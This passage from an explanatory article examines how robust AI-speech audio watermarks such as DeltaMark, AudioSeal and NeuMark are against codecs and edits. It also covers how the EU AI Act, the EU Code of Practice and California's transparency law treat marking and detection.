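To see why the mark survives, Brulec and colleagues put marked audio through EnCodec again at 24 kbps and measured how much of the shift remained in its original direction. About 46% of DeltaMark's shift remained, compared with 24% of a random shift of the same size. Shuffling DeltaMark's shift in time made little difference (42%), but shuffling it across channels removed the advantage (25%). Evidently, EnCodec preserves some channels better than others, and DeltaMark learned during training to concentrate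 its shift in those channels.

A version of DeltaMark trained without any codec among its distortions did nearly as well at presence detection as the codec-trained version. Brulec and colleagues detected its mark in 87% of clips after four passes through EnCodec, compared with 89% for the codec-trained version and 11% for AudioSeal. Most of this robustness must therefore come from where the mark is placed, although codec training did help with the payload.

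A watermark that survives one codec may not survive another. Brulec and colleagues tested DAC, a codec not used to train DeltaMark. With seven codebooks, they detected DeltaMark in 96.5% of clips, AudioSeal in 55.2% and WavMark in none. With TiCodec, another codec not used in training, they detected DeltaMark in only 6.9% and the other two in none. Small changes in settings also matter. With nine DAC codebooks instead of seven, they recovered AudioSeal's full payload from 90% of clips and DeltaMark's from 76%.

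DeltaMark lowers audio quality more than AudioSeal or WavMark, with a PESQ score of 3.32 against their 4.48 and 4.26. Passing unmarked audio through the same encoder and decoder gave 3.89, so part of the loss comes from the codec and would shrink with a better one. With white noise added, the detector also flagged 15.1% of unmarked clips at a threshold meant to give about 1% false alarms.

Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) tried a similar approach in *NeuMark*, putting the mark in all eight layers of SpeechTokenizer, a codec whose layers describe speech in increasingly fine detail. On a detection score where 0.5 is chance, two versions of NeuMark scored 0.95 to 1.00 on DAC, which was not used in their training. They scored 0.50 and 0.51 on WavTokenizer, which compresses speech into a single layer. Detection worked fairly well after speed changes of up to 20%, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90, while AudioSeal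 and WavMark both scored 0.51.

A mark can survive a codec without being built into one, however. Chernin and Fetaya's retrained version of Timbre's design, which writes to the spectrogram, withstood even TiCodec fairly well. It also scored between 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1 after two neural denoisers that weren't used in its training. Denoisers defeated every scheme that O'Reilly and colleagues tested, so this is a considerable improvement.

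Özer and colleagues doubt that such progress can last. When they retrained AudioSeal with DAC among the distortions, its bit accuracy on DAC rose only from 52% to 60%, and it still never recovered a full payload. They argue that if watermarks and codecs both keep improving, codecs will eventually remove the watermarks. A perfect codec would give the same output for any two recordings that sound identical, so it would erase any truly inaudible watermark.

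This argument is sound for a mark that must leave a recording sounding exactly the same. AI-generated speech doesn't have that constraint, since there is no original to preserve. A generator could in principle encode a mark in the timing, pitch or pronunciation of the speech, all of which a good codec has to keep. O'Reilly and colleagues call current marks "shallow" because the marks don't alter these features. It is not yet known whether deeper marks could hold enough information and still let the speech sound natural.

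### Can a watermark be patched?

Developers can still change the software that reads a watermark, even though, as Wen and colleagues object, nobody can replace the mark in files already in circulation. Brulec and colleagues first trained DeltaMark to carry a payload, then built its presence detector using features the finished extractor already produced, without changing the embedder. Developers could likewise update AudioSeal's extractor to check each clip in both polarities, which would help with recordings people have already downloaded.

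Such updates work only if some of the mark is left. When a detector scores no better than chance, as AudioSeal's does after WavTokenizer, the mark may be gone, or it may survive in a form the detector misses. If Wen and colleagues had reported only passes and failures, Timbre's flipped bits would have counted as a complete loss.

Developers can also improve the marks they add to new audio. After Özer and colleagues retrained AudioSeal, its bit accuracy under polarity inversion rose from 18% to 98%. SilentCipher's accuracy after MP3 compression rose from 54% to 98%. A company that runs a speech generator can quickly switch to the better mark, and everything it generates afterwards will carry it. A record label that has already sold millions of copies gains much less, so the "cannot be patched" objection is stronger for copyright protection than for labelling new AI audio.

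When a watermark is replaced, verifiers have to keep the old extractor for as long as old recordings matter, and each extra detector adds false alarms. Ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of unmarked clips. To keep the total at 1%, each would need a rate of about 0.1%, and the stricter thresholds would miss more of the damaged marks that the updates were meant to recover.

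## What does the result mean for laws that require AI audio to be marked?

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer speech generators in the EU to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that it is synthetic. The same rule covers other synthetic audio, images, video and text. The marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

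The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and that extension has now ended. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

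The Act doesn't require marks to be impossible to remove, so companies aren't necessarily in breach just because Wen and colleagues found that no scheme survived every distortion. The finding does affect how robust a regulator can reasonably expect the marks to be.

To decide how to mark AI audio, companies can follow a voluntary guide, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues. The European Commission announced the final text on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Following the guide doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the law, but regulators will check whether companies that signed the guide follow it.

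### Two layers, judged together

Companies that sign the Code accept that no single marking technique meets all four of the Act's requirements for most content that can spread online. They commit to putting at least two marks on audio: signed metadata stating that the content is AI-generated, and an inaudible watermark. A company may later rely on one technique if it can prove to the regulator that the technique works at least as well.

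Signatories may also add fingerprinting, which means storing a condensed description of each output and comparing later copies with it. This needs no hidden signal, so it could recognise a clip after someone removed the watermark. But the company has to keep a record of everything it generates, and fingerprinting alone doesn't count as sufficient.

Regulators judge the layers together, not one by one. Suppose that the metadata survives with probability p and the watermark with probability q, independently of each other. The chance that at least one survives is

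1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, this comes to 0.92, better than either layer alone. If someone plays the audio through a loudspeaker and records it, the new file has none of the old metadata, so p = 0 and the formula reduces to q. The watermark is then the only layer left, and even Timbre, the best scheme in the re-recording tests, kept no usable payload at five metres.

The formula also overestimates how many copies keep at least one layer whenever the same events destroy both. Suppose half of all copies are untouched files, in which both layers survive, and half are re-recordings, in which the metadata is always lost and the watermark survives 40% of the time. Then p is 0.5 and q is 0.7, so the formula gives 85%. The true figure is 70%, the same as for the watermark alone, because the metadata never survives where the watermark doesn't.

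Metadata helps most when an edit destroys the watermark but leaves the metadata intact. Voice conversion could be such a case. It defeated every watermark that Wen and colleagues tried it on, so identifying the original audio as AI-generated would depend almost entirely on the metadata. Signatories to the Code promise to keep existing metadata, where technically feasible, when their systems transform someone else's audio. A voice converter from one of these companies would also have to mark its own output.

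### What a mark has to survive

Signatories to the Code promise that their marks will withstand ordinary processing as far as technically feasible. It lists changes made to the audio in place (adding or removing noise, filtering, recompression, voice enhancement), changes that desynchronise it (cropping, pitch shifting, time stretching), and playing it aloud and recording it again.

Nearly every signal edit that defeated a watermark in the 2025 study is on this list. Pitch shifting, which defeated all nine schemes, and noise removal, which hid all five watermarks in O'Reilly and colleagues' tests, both count as ordinary processing rather than attacks. Neural codecs aren't named, but "recompression" could well cover them.

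A company whose watermark failed under a pitch shift would have a weak defence if it argued that surviving one wasn't feasible, because MaskMark can survive pitch shifts. The defence would be stronger if the watermark had to survive the whole list of edits, since MaskMark failed against low-bitrate speech codecs. Each new scheme that survives a difficult edit weakens this defence for other companies, unless the scheme costs too much or spoils the sound.

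The robustness measure sets no passing score and doesn't specify how strong the edits should be, so companies have wide discretion over their tests. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, signatories test their marks against internal ones, and regulators can review the results. A company could, for example, test pitch shifts of only a tenth of a semitone. That would move a sound at 2,000 Hz by about 12 Hz, half the distance between two of Timbre's frequency bands. A scheme that passes this test could easily fail at a full semitone, and the company could still describe it as robust to pitch shifting.

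Signatories measure robustness by how accurately they detect AI content, including how often they flag other content by mistake. Some of the payload failures in the 2025 study therefore wouldn't count against a company, because a detector may still find the watermark even if it misreads the payload.

The commitment on deliberate attacks is looser. Signatories agree to assess how well their marks withstand copying, removal, regeneration and modification, and they choose which attacks are plausible for their product. They measure this by whether they can detect tampering. This measure works better for forged marks than for erased ones, because a clean removal leaves no mark to examine.

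Signatories must also give people a way to check whether content came from their systems, generally free of charge. A public detector can help attackers too, because they can use it to find the weakest edit that removes the mark and so preserve the most sound quality. If a one-semitone shift removes a mark, and smaller shifts remove it only above some threshold, an attacker can find that threshold to within a hundredth of a semitone in about seven checks by repeatedly halving the range. The Code encourages limits on how often people can query a detector, which could block an attack that needs thousands of queries but would be unlikely to stop this one.

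Independent researchers get free access with unlimited requests. They could use this access to run tests like those of Wen and colleagues on closed commercial systems.

A signatory that replaces its detector must also make sure the new one can still read the marks in old recordings. If the company shuts down without a replacement, it gives the regulators any detector it developed itself.

Checking a clip against every company's detector would be slow and would produce more false alarms. Signatories must therefore adopt a way to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a common access method, share a detector, or add a signpost, a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to run. A signpost would avoid most of the needless checks. But attackers could read it too, and if they removed it, the person checking the clip would again have to try one detector after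 another.

### California asks for more

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, covers images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026), the same day the EU's marking duty began.

The state rewrote the law less than two months later. SB 1000 took effect immediately on 30 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The earlier version covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, but the law now applies, with a few exemptions, to any generator publicly accessible in California. Providers must embed a hidden "latent disclosure" that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

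Read literally, that is a standard that neither signed metadata nor any of the nine schemes in the 2025 study meets.

Summaries of the Californian rule differ on what "technically feasible" qualifies. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, says in its summary of AB 853 that the disclosure had to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove only to the extent technically feasible. Morrison Foerster applies the qualifier to the duty to embed a disclosure and lists the durability requirement separately. If courts apply it to durability as well, the Californian rule is close to the EU's. Otherwise, it may require something that no published scheme can deliver.

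California also requires more information. Under the European code, a company needs to record only that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and naming the company or system is optional. The Californian disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website.

A 16-bit payload is too small to give every clip its own identifier. A service that generated a million clips a day would run out of identifiers in about an hour and a half, and numbering a year's output would take 29 bits. A company could put the full record in the metadata and a 29-bit key in the watermark as a backup. The payload would then have to survive, not just a detectable watermark, so the payload failures in the 2025 study matter more in California than in the EU.

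In August 2026, Morgan Lewis put the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, so a violation that lasted 30 days could cost $150,000. Only public authorities can bring a case.

California has also approved a ban on deleting digital watermarks, which the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists among the measures signed on 30 September. The ban could be difficult to enforce because people also shift pitch and clean up noise for ordinary reasons, and the edited file may not show why someone made the change.

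### Labelling honest output and catching deception

A law that requires AI audio to be marked can label the output of companies that cooperate, and it can help catch people who hide where a recording came from. Removable watermarks are much better suited to the first aim.

A watermark that an expert could remove in seconds can still work for most synthetic voice-overs, because the people who post them have no reason to attack it. Many watermarks survive ordinary compression, so a platform can then label the file automatically. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for such provenance data and show users what they find. Anyone who wants an unlabelled clip has to remove the watermark, and some people won't know how or won't bother.

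ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, adopted Google's SynthID watermark in June 2026, and a public detector followed in October. The Code allows companies to share a watermark, although each company remains responsible for its own compliance. Sharing leaves people with fewer detectors to try, but anyone who finds a way to remove SynthID can use it on audio from every company that relies on that watermark.

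A SynthID check detects only SynthID watermarks, so it cannot distinguish a recording of a real person from AI-generated speech that has a different watermark or none. That includes speech ElevenLabs generated before it adopted SynthID.

Marking laws are seriously limited when someone intends to deceive, because that person can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output. If the watermark is added after the audio is generated, anyone running the software on their own computer can skip that step. Signatories that develop models are encouraged to build the watermark into the generation process, which should make it harder to switch off. From January 2027, California law will also bar hosting sites from knowingly offering generators that don't add disclosures. Neither measure affects copies of generators that people have already downloaded.

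The deceiver can also start with marked audio and remove the mark. Signatories promise not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to get around the marks, but denoisers and pitch shifters have other purposes. In California, a system that makes only a "minor modification" doesn't have to add its own disclosure. A denoiser may well fall under that exception, in which case it could remove one company's watermark without adding another.

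Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation without relying on a mark, could in principle catch both kinds of evasion. The Code makes it optional because its drafters didn't consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

EU law also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. For audio, signatories can do this with a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning. Listeners can understand it without any software, but anyone who reposts the clip can cut the disclaimer off.

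Someone could also add an AI watermark to a genuine recording to make it look fake. If the watermarking scheme is open source, the software to do this is publicly available. A politician, for example, could mark a damaging recording of themselves and claim it was AI-generated.

The more common mistake will probably be treating a clean scan as proof that a recording is real. The strength of a clean scan as evidence depends on who made the audio. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 clips, mostly from people with nothing to hide, and 200 of the clips are AI-generated. The detector finds a mark in 140 of the 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the 800 real clips. That leaves 852 clips with clean scans, 60 of them AI-generated, so a clean scan lowers the chance that a clip is AI-generated from 20% to about 7%.

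Now suppose a bank checks 1,000 recordings of suspicious phone calls, half of them synthetic. The callers have tried to avoid marks, and the detector finds a mark in only 50 of the 500 synthetic calls. A clean result lowers the chance that a call is synthetic from 50% to just under 48%, which is almost useless to the bank. A positive result is still useful, because 50 of the 55 flagged calls are synthetic.

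The wording of a detector's results therefore matters. Signatories have to present results clearly and, where feasible, show whether they come from metadata, a watermark or something else. "No SynthID watermark found" would be accurate, but "Not AI-generated" would be wrong for 60 of the platform's clean clips and 450 of the bank's.
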